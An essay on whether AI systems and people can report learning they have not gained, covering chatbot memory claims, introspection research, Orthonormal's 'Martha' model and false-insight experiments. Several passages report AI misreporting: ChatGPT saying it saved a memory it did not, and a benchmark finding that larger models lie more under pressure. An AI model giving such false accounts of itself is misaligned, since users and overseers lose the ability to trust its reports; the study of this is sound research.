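# Can an artificial learner report knowledge it has not gained? The evidence on machines' reports of their own learning

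## What it means for a machine to report that it has learned something

An artificial learner is a computer system whose later behaviour or beliefs depend on what it has taken in. Some artificial learners, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, also produce language, including statements about themselves. A chatbot may say that it has absorbed a correction or picked up a new fact. A *report of learning* is a system's statement that it has learned something, or of what it has learned. Either the report or the learning can occur without the other. A 2011 thought experiment about a designed mind called Martha depended on that possibility, which has since become an everyday concern with chatbots.

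In a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, titled *Fails to update memory even though it says it has*, a user describes telling ChatGPT that any text pasted without a question was text to revise. ChatGPT replied that it had added this preference to its memory. The user checked the memory and found nothing new, although ChatGPT did follow the instruction for the rest of the conversation. A clearer example would be a system that says it now understands a lesson but gives exactly the same answers on a quiz after the lesson as it did before.

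The quiz tests for *belief change*, a difference between what the system treats as true before and after some input or training, across many questions and uses. One changed answer is not enough. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether language models lie, uses a working standard for what a model believes. It counts the model's answer to a factual question as a belief if nothing pushes the model to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. The researchers asked each neutral question three times, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and recorded "no belief" where the answers conflicted.

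A model can acknowledge new information and still fail this standard. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and clarified them a turn later. In their example, a user asks for a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that it is an engineering post-mortem. The assistant accepts the correction, but its draft still reads like a board paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first, with the same information in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that some of this gap may reflect the weight models give to recent text. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the grading. Still, a model's acknowledgment of a correction is weak evidence that the correction has changed how it does the task.

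### Where a language model can change

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of machine memory, lists three places where a language model can keep something new: its weights, its context window and an external store.

The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. Developers normally freeze them before release. A change to the weights persists across all later conversations until someone changes them again.

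The context window holds the text of the current conversation, which the model works from at every turn. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that a conversation does not change the model itself. A different model given the transcript would carry on as if it had been there from the start. When the conversation ends, the model loses whatever it learned from it.

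The external store is usually a file of notes. Software around the model saves them and puts the relevant ones into the context window of later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, so a memory can outlive the chat it came from. "Temporary" chats don't create or update memories. Notes persist until someone deletes them, but Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, point out that the model's weights after any number of sessions (θₜ) equal its weights at the start (θ₀). They compare the arrangement to a person who writes a lesson in a diary and has it only when consulting the diary. By the definition above, the chatbot with its notes is a learner, but the frozen model inside it has learned nothing from those sessions and, without the notes, answers as it did on the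 first day.

A report of learning can therefore be true of one place where information is stored and false of another. In the forum case, the conversation had changed but the memory file had not, so "I have learned your preference" was true for about an hour but not for the period the user cared about. Users also err in the other direction. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, suspected that one of the most common misconceptions about chatbots was that they learn directly from everything people type. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if a setting allows it, but that happens in later training, after the conversation in which a chatbot might claim to have updated itself. A model's weights do not have to stay frozen, however. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that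 adjusts its own weights. The researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair.

To study reports of learning, researchers have to make a known change to the model. They usually do this by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Because they pick the examples, they know what the model ought to have learned, though they still have to check that it did.

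Fine-tuning often adds an *adapter*, a small set of weights that changes the model. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that the original weights stay fixed. The common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), multiplies two thin tables of weights and adds the result to a large one. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it, the size used in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), needs 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which makes it easy to compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

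*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. They depend on both the weights and the text. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, treats them as short-term memory that need not last into the next conversation. Researchers can alter activations directly, without changing the weights or the visible text.

### Four outcomes

Once researchers know whether a system has learned something, they can sort its answer to "have you learned this?" into one of four classes. If the system has learned it, reporting it is a *correct report*, and denying it or failing to mention it is *missed learning*. If it has not, a claim to have learned is a *false report of learning* and a "no" is a *correct denial*. The classes apply to each claim separately, so a model that has learned chess openings but reports only that it has learned French has made a false report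 about French and failed to report what it learned about chess.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives real examples of every class of answer, although its experiments changed activations only momentarily and involved no learning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the altered concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and it never reported an alteration in 100 trials without one. In one miss, with the concept "ocean" active, a model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Some model variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals claimed to detect alterations when there were none.

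Researchers can learn very little from the rate of correct reports alone. Suppose they make 200 copies of a model, teach a new fact to 100 of them, confirm that those copies learned it, and leave the other 100 unchanged. They ask every copy whether it has learned anything new, then repeat the experiment with a different model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports (of 100 changed copies) | 90 | 60 |
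| Missed learning (of 100 changed copies) | 10 | 40 |
| False reports (of 100 unchanged copies) | 85 | 5 |
| Correct denials (of 100 unchanged copies) | 15 | 95 |

A "yes" from model B is more reliable than one from model A, although model A has the better headline result. Model B's copies said yes 65 times and were right 60 times (92%). Model A's copies said yes 175 times and were right only 90 times (51%), about what a coin flip would give.

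Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, puts the two rates into one number, d′. In the notation of Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*,

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the rate of correct reports among changed copies, F the rate of false reports among unchanged ones, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve. Model A scores 1.28 − 1.04, or about 0.25. Model B scores 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.90. A model that always answers yes, as Ferrara observes, has perfect detection and a d′ of zero. Real data can come close to that. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), where models had to tell items they had imagined from items they had been shown, all of them recognised the imagined items almost every time. The differences in d′ between models came from false alarms alone.

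Even model B's figure depends on how common learning is. In the example, learning happened half the time. If only 10 conversations in 1,000 lead to learning, the same rates give 6 correct reports and about 50 false ones, so roughly one "yes" in nine is true.

### Accuracy and honesty

A report of learning is accurate if it matches what happened to the system, and honest if it matches what the system believes happened. Ren and colleagues separate the two by comparing a model's statement with the truth and with the belief the model shows when not under pressure. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is made so that the listener will accept it, and an inaccuracy as a false belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more under pressure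 (the correlation with honesty was −0.60).

A machine can sincerely report that it has learned something and be wrong. For example, a chatbot may assume that it saves what users tell it, and say so, when the saving has failed. A model can also make a true report insincerely. It may claim progress to please the user while assuming it has learned nothing, even though its training did change it.

The forum user wrote that ChatGPT "continues to lie". Another post, *ChatGPT-4 and the Illusion of Learning*, which a user had ChatGPT write after a similar disappointment, calls such promises close to deceit. Both posts describe false statements, but neither has evidence of what the system took to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that without some insight into that, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined". The term *false report of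 learning* therefore covers any false report by a system that it has learned something, whether or not the system is trying to deceive.

A machine's report can also be true without being based on what it describes, as when the machine guesses luckily or repeats something by rote. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that description. It would give the same description even if its design were different.

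A model's report about itself can also come from general knowledge of how models behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve model configurations to predict how often they would, for example, drop a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it about as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves correlated with it better, at 0.35. Reports of learning might fare differently from predictions of behaviour, but they need the same comparison, because a model that says it has learned to be more careful may only be describing what models usually learn.

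### What would count as introspection

Researchers call a self-report introspective when it is connected in the right way to what it describes, but they disagree about what that connection must be. Comșa and Shanahan require only that the report accurately describe an internal state or mechanism and that a causal process link that state to the report. They applied this definition to two replies from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini was asked to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing, and they attributed this to mimicry of human writers. In the second, the model wrote a sentence and judged from it whether its *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. They accepted this as minimal introspection because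 they found a causal chain from the setting to the style of the sentence to the model's judgment.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. Someone who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever would meet it without looking inward. When they repeated the temperature task on four models, the models nearly always judged their temperature to be "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it.

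The thermometer reader lacks *privileged access*, meaning information a system has about itself that an outsider could not get from the same inputs and outputs. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) had already included this requirement when it defined introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from the training data alone. Formally, a model M1 has introspective access to a fact if M1 reports it correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" fails this test, even when true, because the training data or the prompt probably contains it.

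To apply the test, researchers fine-tuned pairs of models to predict properties of one model's answers, such as the second character of a reply, then asked both to predict the same properties on tasks left out of training. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Models lost this advantage in predicting themselves on some tasks, including predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "are you sure?"

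Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later found in *Me, Myself, and π* that models, without special training, generally predicted their own behavior better than other models did, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. Lindsey sets a stricter standard, requiring among other things that a model internally represent its own state as such before describing it.

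Both definitions are hard to apply to learning. A model could meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition by answering a quiz before and after fine-tuning and reporting how its answers changed, but anyone with both sets of answers could report the same thing. The definition of Binder and colleagues is hard to apply because the training data that causes the learning is also public evidence of it. A second model that read the fine-tuning examples could often guess what the first had learned. The examples are much weaker evidence of whether the model learned what they taught and what else changed in it, so a report on those questions could show privileged access. One of their experiments comes close to testing this. They took a GPT-4o that could already predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 samples of another model's behaviour, none of which asked it about itself. On prompts where its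 behaviour had shifted, its self-predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They count this as indirect evidence of introspection, reasoning that a different model trained on the same samples would be unlikely to shift in the same way.

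## A designed mind that says it has learned something and cannot say what

A change inside a system can make it report that it has learned something without giving it anything to describe. The thought experiment about Martha, which began as a reply to an older story about a scientist called Mary, shows one way this could happen.

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a woman, Mary, who has normal eyes but grows up in entirely black, white and grey surroundings. There she learns every physical fact about colour vision. One day she steps outside and sees colour for the first time. It seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that some facts about experience are not physical. Philosophers still disagree about this argument, known as the knowledge argument, and Jackson himself later rejected it.

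In May 2011 a pseudonymous writer, orthonormal, discussed the story in three posts on the forum LessWrong. In the first, *Seeing Red*, Mary is colourblind from birth because of faulty retinas, and an operation repairs them. She wakes up, looks at an apple and exclaims that she now knows what red looks like. Orthonormal set out to build a simple model of a mind that would react the same way, rather than argue about whether she is right. The reaction had to follow from how the model's parts worked and could not be programmed in directly. If a model with only ordinary physical parts reacts like Mary, her reaction alone cannot prove that she has found a non-physical fact.

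Orthonormal looked for clues in which experiences seem impossible to put into words. Someone who has never counted past 100 and now counts 113 sheep does not feel they have discovered what 113 looks like, because counting is conscious from start to finish. Someone who tastes pineapple for the first time may struggle to describe the flavour, but nobody tries to describe how pineapple feels in the small intestine, because digestion rarely reaches awareness. The difficulty arises with things that people are aware of but process mostly unconsciously, such as colours and tastes. The model therefore needed the ability to learn and a division between a small part that can talk and a larger part that cannot.

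### How Martha's mind works

Martha's mind is a network of simple parts, called nodes, joined by links of varying strength. A node may stand for an object, a person, an emotion, a memory or an action. When a node becomes active, it affects its neighbours and can change the links around it. No inner Martha watches the network. In the model, being hungry consists entirely of the hunger node becoming active, activating the nodes for eating nearby food and for planning how to get some, and dampening others.

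Orthonormal suggests picturing the network as nodes that repel one another and links that pull them together. The network settles where these forces balance. A single new link in the right place can upset that balance and set off a cascade of changes that reorganises much of the network.

Martha is listening to a story, a thinly disguised *Star Wars*. A young hero trains under an old warrior, who once taught both the hero's father and a villain. The old warrior says the villain killed the father. The villain then kills the old warrior too, and Martha expects the hero to avenge both men. When the hero and the villain fight, the villain reveals that he is the hero's father. The nodes for the villain and the father merge in Martha's network, and many others have to shift. The old warrior must have lied, the hero may be open to the same corruption, and killing the villain would no longer make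 a happy ending. Martha had also learned something new earlier in the story, when the villain hired some bounty hunters, but that fact changed very little else in her network.

A system can undergo a large change without being able to report it. An old vacuum-tube computer had no way to detect that a moth had died in one of its relays, and computers needed a great deal of engineering before they could report most of their own faults. Martha needs two more pieces of equipment before she can report a change in herself.

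The first is the *reportable part* of her mind, the nodes that connect to language, which orthonormal calls the "conscious subgraph". These nodes can make her speak, write, point or think in words. Martha's species evolved language because some information is worth sharing, such as the fact that a mammoth is nearby. Most of the network has no connection to language, because raw visual data would take too long to describe and the details of digestion are no use to others. A large visual process that recognises red objects, for example, lies outside the reportable part. It can still strengthen the links between Martha's ideas of apples, fire engines and the word "red", which she can talk about. She could match a shade of red much more exactly with paint than with words, because painting draws on the visual process directly.

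The second is the *learning detector*, which orthonormal calls the "learning agent". Some news, such as an important piece of gossip, rearranges a great deal in Martha's mind. Her friends' minds have a similar structure, so it would probably rearrange a great deal in theirs too, and evolution favoured individuals who passed it on. The detector works in four steps:

1. It becomes active when the reportable part rearranges on a large scale.
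2. It traces the cascade of changes back to the most basic new node or link in the reportable part.
3. It forms the thought "I just learned X", where X is that node or link.
4. It stores a stronger memory of X and strengthens that memory's links to language, so that X comes to mind when Martha talks about related things.

All four steps work for the story of the villain. The reportable part rearranges itself, and the detector traces the changes to the new link between "villain" and "father" and to the memory of a deep mechanical voice revealing the secret. Martha correctly reports that she has learned something, and she includes the twist when she retells the story.

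### Martha sees colour

If Martha were in Mary's position, she would have all the mental equipment for colour vision, but it would never have been active. She would know which objects are which colours, which colours lie between which others, and the red, green and blue values that specify cherry red or lime green on a computer screen. She would also have a good model of her own mind, including the learning detector.

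Then her colour vision switches on. The visual processes outside the reportable part form a vast number of new links. They also affect the nodes that Martha can talk about, so her ideas of apples, cherries and "red" become more tightly linked than before. The detector fires because it responds to the size of this rearrangement in the reportable part.

The detector searches where the reportable part has changed most, which is Martha's knowledge of colours, and finds no new link there. Martha had already linked "apple" to "red", and "red" to its numerical values. The new links that started the cascade are all in the visual processes, where the detector does not search. After a dozen failed attempts, it still has nothing to put in place of X. The thought of having learned something has formed anyway, and its only detail is the area where the search failed. Martha says that she has learned something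 about colours, but she cannot say what.

The same rules give different results for other events:

| Event | Change in the reportable part | New link there? | What Martha reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villain proves to be the hero's father | Large | Yes | She has learned that the villain is the father |
| She counts 113 sheep, her highest count so far | Small | Yes, a trivial one | Nothing |
| She digests a new food | Almost none | No | Nothing |
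| She sees colour for the first time | Large | No | She has learned something about colours and cannot say what |

The detector can also miss changes. If Martha's body adapts to the new food, she will not mention it. Orthonormal designed the detector to ignore such changes because communicating them would have no benefit.

Martha knows about the detector and the limits of its search, so she could predict in detail how she will react to colour, including the feeling that she has learned something she cannot express. She will still have that feeling, because describing new links in her visual processes does not create them. When the links do form, they rearrange the reportable part, and the detector responds to that change whatever Martha believes about it. Similarly, *Seeing Red* points out that knowing an optical illusion is an illusion does not stop people from seeing it.

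Her foresight could still affect what she does next. The model allows Martha to add that her detector has probably misfired. If she did, a listener would hear both her report of a strange feeling and an accurate explanation of it.

### Would Martha really have nothing to say?

One reader objected in the comments that Martha would have plenty to say. The reader argued that once her visual processes started handling colour, new nodes for the main colours would appear in the reportable part and merge with her existing nodes for colour words. The detector would find them, and Martha would say with confidence that she had learned what red looks like. The reader thought the same thing happens to people who gain an extra sense, for example from a belt that signals north or small magnets implanted under the skin. Another reader added that Martha would remember seeing red and could refer back to the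 memory to say that red experiences are like *that*.

The objection is good partly because it relies on a rule already in the model. Orthonormal says in a footnote that Martha forms new nodes from recurring patterns. After seeing a few coconuts, she has a node for them, and their taste and texture become attached to it later. The posts then leave this out for simplicity. Without a reason to treat colours differently from coconuts, the claim that the search finds nothing looks like a result of that simplification. The objection also fits the original story better, because Mary says that she knows what red looks like, rather than that she has learned something she can't identify.

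Suppose Martha does form a new node for the look of red. She can now answer "what did you learn?", but "what does it look like?" is as hard to answer as before. The new node links to the visual process, and she can use it to recognise and remember red things. But the process itself still has no connection to language, so she can't describe how it works from the inside. She can only name examples, make comparisons or point.

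The objection is a stronger challenge to the idea that Martha's report is false than to the reply to Jackson. In the original version, she reports learning although the reportable part contains no new fact. In the revised version, it contains a new node, and her report correctly picks it out. Whether that node gives her knowledge, and of what kind, depends on what counts as learning, which the mechanism alone cannot settle. The reply to Jackson holds in both versions, because ordinary parts following simple rules still produce a mind that insists it has learned something from seeing red, even though it already had all the facts.

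A different reader asked why Martha would report anything when the search fails, rather than simply feel that nothing had changed. Orthonormal replied that the detector happens to work this way but could have worked differently, and compared the result to déjà vu, in which people seem to become aware of a failed search through memory. This concession matters because Martha's strange report depends on a design in which the detector signals that learning has occurred before identifying what was learned. If it signaled only after identifying what was learned, she would never make an empty report, but she would also fail to report real learning that began outside the reportable part. There are better repairs, but each has to deal with this trade-off.

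The model shows that a mind can report learning something without having a new fact to report, if the report comes from a detector that reacts to the size of a change and looks for the cause in only one place. It gives no evidence that people work this way. Orthonormal thought that the division in Martha's mind matched the human one fairly well, but also said in *Seeing Red* that the argument does not need Martha to be a good model of people. When a reader asked what new predictions the model made, orthonormal had none. No one had built Martha, although orthonormal thought her parts were simple enough to program.

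### A program that cannot name its colours

Six years later, two people did program part of the idea, though they drew on other sources. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small Python program that Buck Shlegeris wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Illusionists hold that consciousness lacks the special, inexpressible properties it seems to have, and they try to explain why it seems to have them. Critics often complain that illusionists never spell out the mechanism. Muehlhauser picked a few mechanisms that philosophers had suggested, and Shlegeris tried to turn them into working code.

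The program accepts two kinds of command, one that shows it a colour and one that asks it a question. Each colour is a number from 0 to 255, so 20 might be red and 21 very close to red. The program stores the numbers in the order it receives them. To answer questions it uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, which works out what follows from a given list of assumptions. Z3 receives only the sizes of the differences between the stored numbers, not the numbers themselves.

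The program can answer some questions using only the differences. When asked whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, it says yes if the difference is zero and no otherwise. It can also tell whether the first colour was more like the second or the third. But when asked whether the fourth colour was 20, it replies "I don't know", although the answer is in its memory.

Simple arithmetic shows why. The numbers form a circle, like a colour wheel, so 255 and 0 are only one step apart. The distance between colours *a* and *b* is

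d(a, b) = min(|a − b|, 256 − |a − b|).

Suppose the program has seen colours 20, 25 and 200. The distances are 5 between the first and second, 76 between the first and third, and 81 between the second and third. Adding the same amount to all three numbers or reversing the direction of the circle leaves these distances unchanged, so 256 × 2 = 512 sets of three colours fit them. In all 512, the first colour is closer to the second than to the third, so Z3 can prove that it is. The first colour is 20 in only two of the sets, so Z3 can neither prove nor disprove that it is 20.

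The program also allows that two agents might see colours differently. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum: strawberries might look to one person the way cucumbers look to another, while both use the word "red" for strawberries. The program assumes that other agents experience the same relations between colours as it does. If another agent's colours were all shifted by 128, those relations would be the same, so the program has no information that could rule this out. *A software agent illustrating some features of an illusionist account of consciousness*, Shlegeris's notes published with the code, includes a sample run in which the program is asked whether any two agents see colours the same. It answers, "Both that statement and its negation are possible."

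In the same run, the program says that an agent can have an illusion of red, but that Shlegeris cannot have an illusion of *experiencing* red. This answer comes from a theory by the philosopher François Kammerer, who thinks people have a built-in idea of what an illusion is. On this idea, someone has an illusion of an apple when they are in the same mental state as when really seeing an apple, but no apple is there. To have an illusion of an experience, they would have to be in the same mental state as when really having the experience, but without having it. The program rules this out as a contradiction. An illusionist would want the program to be wrong about this, just as people supposedly are. According to Muehlhauser, he and Shlegeris did not do the extra work needed to make clear that the program was mistaken.

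Like Martha, the program has information that its language system cannot reach. The design resembles the philosopher David Chalmers's 1990 suggestion about why colours seem strange. He argued that by the time colour information reaches the parts of the brain that produce speech, the original wavelengths are gone and only distinctions remain. People can tell that two patches differ, but when asked how, they can only say that one is red and the other green.

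Unlike Martha, the program has no information about its own construction. Adding that information would not help it name its colours, because the fact that its reasoning system receives only differences rules out none of the 512 possibilities. The most it could do is explain why it cannot determine whether a colour is 20. Martha's self-knowledge has the same limit. But the program has no equivalent of her learning detector and never claims to have learned anything. It shows why a system might be unable to describe what it has stored, but it does not test whether a change in the store could produce a false report of learning.

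Muehlhauser did not think that the program answered the critics of illusionism, or that it came close to mattering morally. The hope had been to keep adding mechanisms until researchers struggled to name a feature of human consciousness that the program lacked. Building the program made this look much less promising. Most of the work went into getting the theorem prover to run, which taught them nothing about consciousness. Muehlhauser had guessed that programming a proposed mechanism would lead to an interesting clarification, such as exposing a hidden contradiction, perhaps 20% of the time. He lowered that estimate afterwards. Three or even five mechanisms would not be enough to make the point, and an explanation of ten would be so long that hardly anyone would read it. The two did not plan to continue, though Muehlhauser was open to funding a more serious attempt by others.

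Shlegeris found that Z3 often failed to prove a result unless the statements were worded in a very particular way. The kind of logic Shlegeris used also could not express a belief that someone holds by default and gives up after hearing an argument. For example, most people assume that everyone sees colours as they do until someone explains the inverted spectrum to them. The program considers an inverted spectrum possible from the start, so it reaches the same conclusion as people without starting from their assumption.

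### False feelings of insight in people

People do seem to have something like a learning detector. When a solution suddenly comes to mind, they often feel a burst of pleasure and certainty, which psychologists call an insight or "Aha" experience. This feeling can be a sign that the solution is right. In *The Phenomenology of Truth* (Laukkonen, 2018), 80 students tried to identify faces, songs and smells. When they took longer to answer, they were right 73% of the time with an Aha moment and 60% without one. Their quick answers were right 91% of the time either way.

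But if the feeling is separate from the idea that comes with it, it should be possible to produce the feeling with one thing and attach it to another. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested this by showing 300 people general-knowledge statements in which one word was scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Half of the 26 statements were false. Participants unscrambled the word, rated how true the statement was from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether they had felt an Aha moment while solving the anagram. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, adds that participants had 20 seconds for each anagram, solved about 60% of them, and reported an Aha moment on 39% of trials.

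People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was especially strong when they had felt an Aha moment (d = 0.629). Working out that "ithlium" is "lithium" gives no evidence about whether lithium is the lightest metal, but the feeling of having got something right seems to have spread to the whole sentence.

The effect also appeared with claims that no one can look up. *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants completed sentences such as "Free will is a powerful oinliusl" and rated them on the same scale. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, then repeated the experiment with 1,500 more. The average rating was 7.21 with an Aha moment and 6.35 without one in the first group, and 7.34 and 6.52 in the second. The differences remained among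 solved anagrams alone, so success alone does not explain them.

But participants reported their own Aha moments after rating the claim, so finding a claim convincing might have made them more inclined to report one. A further experiment, with 1,564 recruits, helps with this problem because the researchers randomized the timing. Some participants solved the anagram as part of the sentence, while others solved it alone and waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. The average rating was 6.94 without the wait and 5.98 with it. When people rated the claims before solving any anagrams, the average was 5.90, so the wait removed almost the whole effect. Claims that came with an Aha moment were rated about 0.9 points higher without the wait and about 0.2 points higher with it. The smaller difference could easily be chance.

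This is good evidence that solving an anagram in a claim while reading it can make the claim seem truer, but weaker evidence that the Aha feeling is the cause. When the researchers looked only at solved anagrams, they could not show that the wait changed the effect of the feeling. The two groups also differed in more than timing. People who solved the anagram inside the sentence had completed the claim themselves and may have trusted it more for that reason.

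In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to a false report of learning. They tried to make people feel an Aha moment about a wrong answer. In each of six rounds, 150 students studied ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solved four anagrams, one of which was meant to mislead them. For the list above, its letters spelled "endanger", but the researchers arranged them to look like "gardener", which differs by one letter and fits the list. Students typed their answer and said whether they had felt an Aha moment.

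Students had an Aha moment about a wrong answer on 37% of the trap anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the other kinds. This was partly because the traps were harder. Students solved about 15% of the traps and about 45% of the anagrams of random words, so the traps gave them more chances to be wrong. But the traps also made wrong answers more convincing. Dividing the rate of false insights by the rate of failure suggests that about 44% of failures on the traps came with an Aha moment, compared with about 15% on the random words.

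A second experiment with 150 people online separated the two tricks. False insights occurred on 24% of the traps with both the related list and the misleading arrangement of letters, 12% with the list alone, 7% with the arrangement alone, and 9% with neither. The feeling of insight apparently depends on how well an answer fits with what is already in a person's mind, and a wrong answer can fit very well. False insights felt slightly weaker than correct ones, at 5.43 against 6.06 on a ten-point scale, so the strength of the feeling gave some indication of whether an answer was correct.

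False insights also occur without such manipulation. In *What about False Insights?*, Danek and Wiley (2017) asked 70 people to work out how 37 magic tricks were done, and some had Aha moments about wrong explanations.

None of these experiments reproduces what happens to Martha. Her detector fires and finds nothing, whereas the students always had an answer in mind, even if it was wrong. They also reported that they had solved something, and no one asked them whether they had learned anything. The results do support the more general idea that the feeling of discovery and its content come from different processes and can be mismatched. But the feeling itself may be accurate, and people may draw the wrong conclusion from it. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (2026) proposes an explanation of this kind for a related finding, that people who unscramble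 a word often believe they have seen it before. They may know that insights are easy to remember, and wrongly infer that anything that comes with an Aha moment must already be in memory.

Martha's foresight has a closer parallel in people. Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023), in *The illusion of insight*, gave 255 people the same kind of trap anagrams and warned some of them beforehand. A simple warning did not change the number of false insights, and a detailed explanation of how the trick worked reduced it only slightly.

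## Whether the agent has really learned nothing

Martha says she has learned something about colours. Her report is false only if seeing colour taught her nothing, and we cannot settle that from her mechanism alone. Philosophers have argued over the same question about Mary since Jackson published her story in 1982. Most people think that Mary learns something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry cites a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary, while still in her room, would not know what it is like to see red.

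The entry divides Jackson's argument into steps:

1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. So she knows all the physical facts about it.
3. There is some knowledge about colour vision that she lacks until she sees colours.
4. So there are facts about colour vision that she does not know until then.
5. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

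Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, must reject a step in the argument. Some deny that Mary lacks any knowledge. Others accept that she does, but deny that there is a fact she lacks. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may well know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, but of a fact he already knew. A learner's report of having learned something can therefore be true even if the learner has learned no new fact.

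### A non-physical fact

On Jackson's original view, both statements are true when Mary makes them. They would be true of an artificial agent only if it had experiences, and inspecting its parts could not show that it did.

The main difficulty for this view is explaining what causes Mary's report. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical fact about redness does not cause Mary to say "so that's what red looks like". Her report would be like a language model's when it correctly calls itself a transformer only because its training text said so. Some dualists, including David Chalmers, reply that knowing one's own experience does not require the experience to cause the belief. Mary may therefore know what her experience is like, but her report does not help listeners tell whether the extra fact exists, because her words would have the same physical causes either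 way.

Jackson came to accept this objection and concluded that the argument must go wrong somewhere. In *Mind and Illusion*, he traces the error to the idea that redness is a property of the experience. He argues that an experience of a tomato represents the tomato as red, and that people can represent things that do not exist, as believers in fairies do. Colour vision detects complicated relations between surfaces and light as quickly as we see roundness, so colours look like simple features of objects. No physical feature fits that appearance, which makes colours seem non-physical.

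On this account, Mary enters a new kind of representational state when she leaves her room. The state is rich in detail and represents colour and shape inseparably. It arises without inference, represents the object as acting on her, and has a distinctive role in changing her beliefs. If she concludes that she has learned something new about how things are, she is wrong. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Torin Alter doubts whether physical terms can fully capture this way of representing. Jackson answers that any state with all five features would have a feel. He appeals to imagination to support this. To picture a football goal from a written description, a reader has to fill in the scorer's size, position and shirt colour all together, and the resulting image has a feel. This example makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it. Still, the five features all concern what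 a state represents and does, so engineers could look for them in a machine.

### An ability

Jackson eventually agreed with Lawrence Nemirow and David Lewis that Mary gains know-how. On their view, knowing what red is like is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine it. Lewis argued that the only alternative is that experience rules out possibilities that physical information leaves open. He thought this alternative conflicted with physicalism and explained nothing that abilities could not. If they are right, Mary's report that she has learned something is true in the same way as the report of someone who has just learned to ride a bicycle.

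Researchers could test such a report by asking the artificial agent to pick out red samples before and after it first receives colour images. If it succeeds only afterwards, it has learned something, since its behaviour now depends on those images. But its beliefs may not have changed, because it could still answer every factual question the same way.

Earl Conee's objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, involves a woman who is very good at visualising shades between ones she has seen. She has never seen cherry red but knows it is midway between two reds she has seen. She could imagine it at any moment but has not yet done so, so she seems to have the ability to imagine cherry red without knowing what it is like. Conversely, a person who cannot imagine colours at all seems to know what green is like while staring at something green. To repair the ability view, Michael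 Tye proposed that a person knows what an experience is like either by having the abilities or by attending to the experience while it lasts. This gives up part of the view, because someone who attends to the experience also knows a fact about it.

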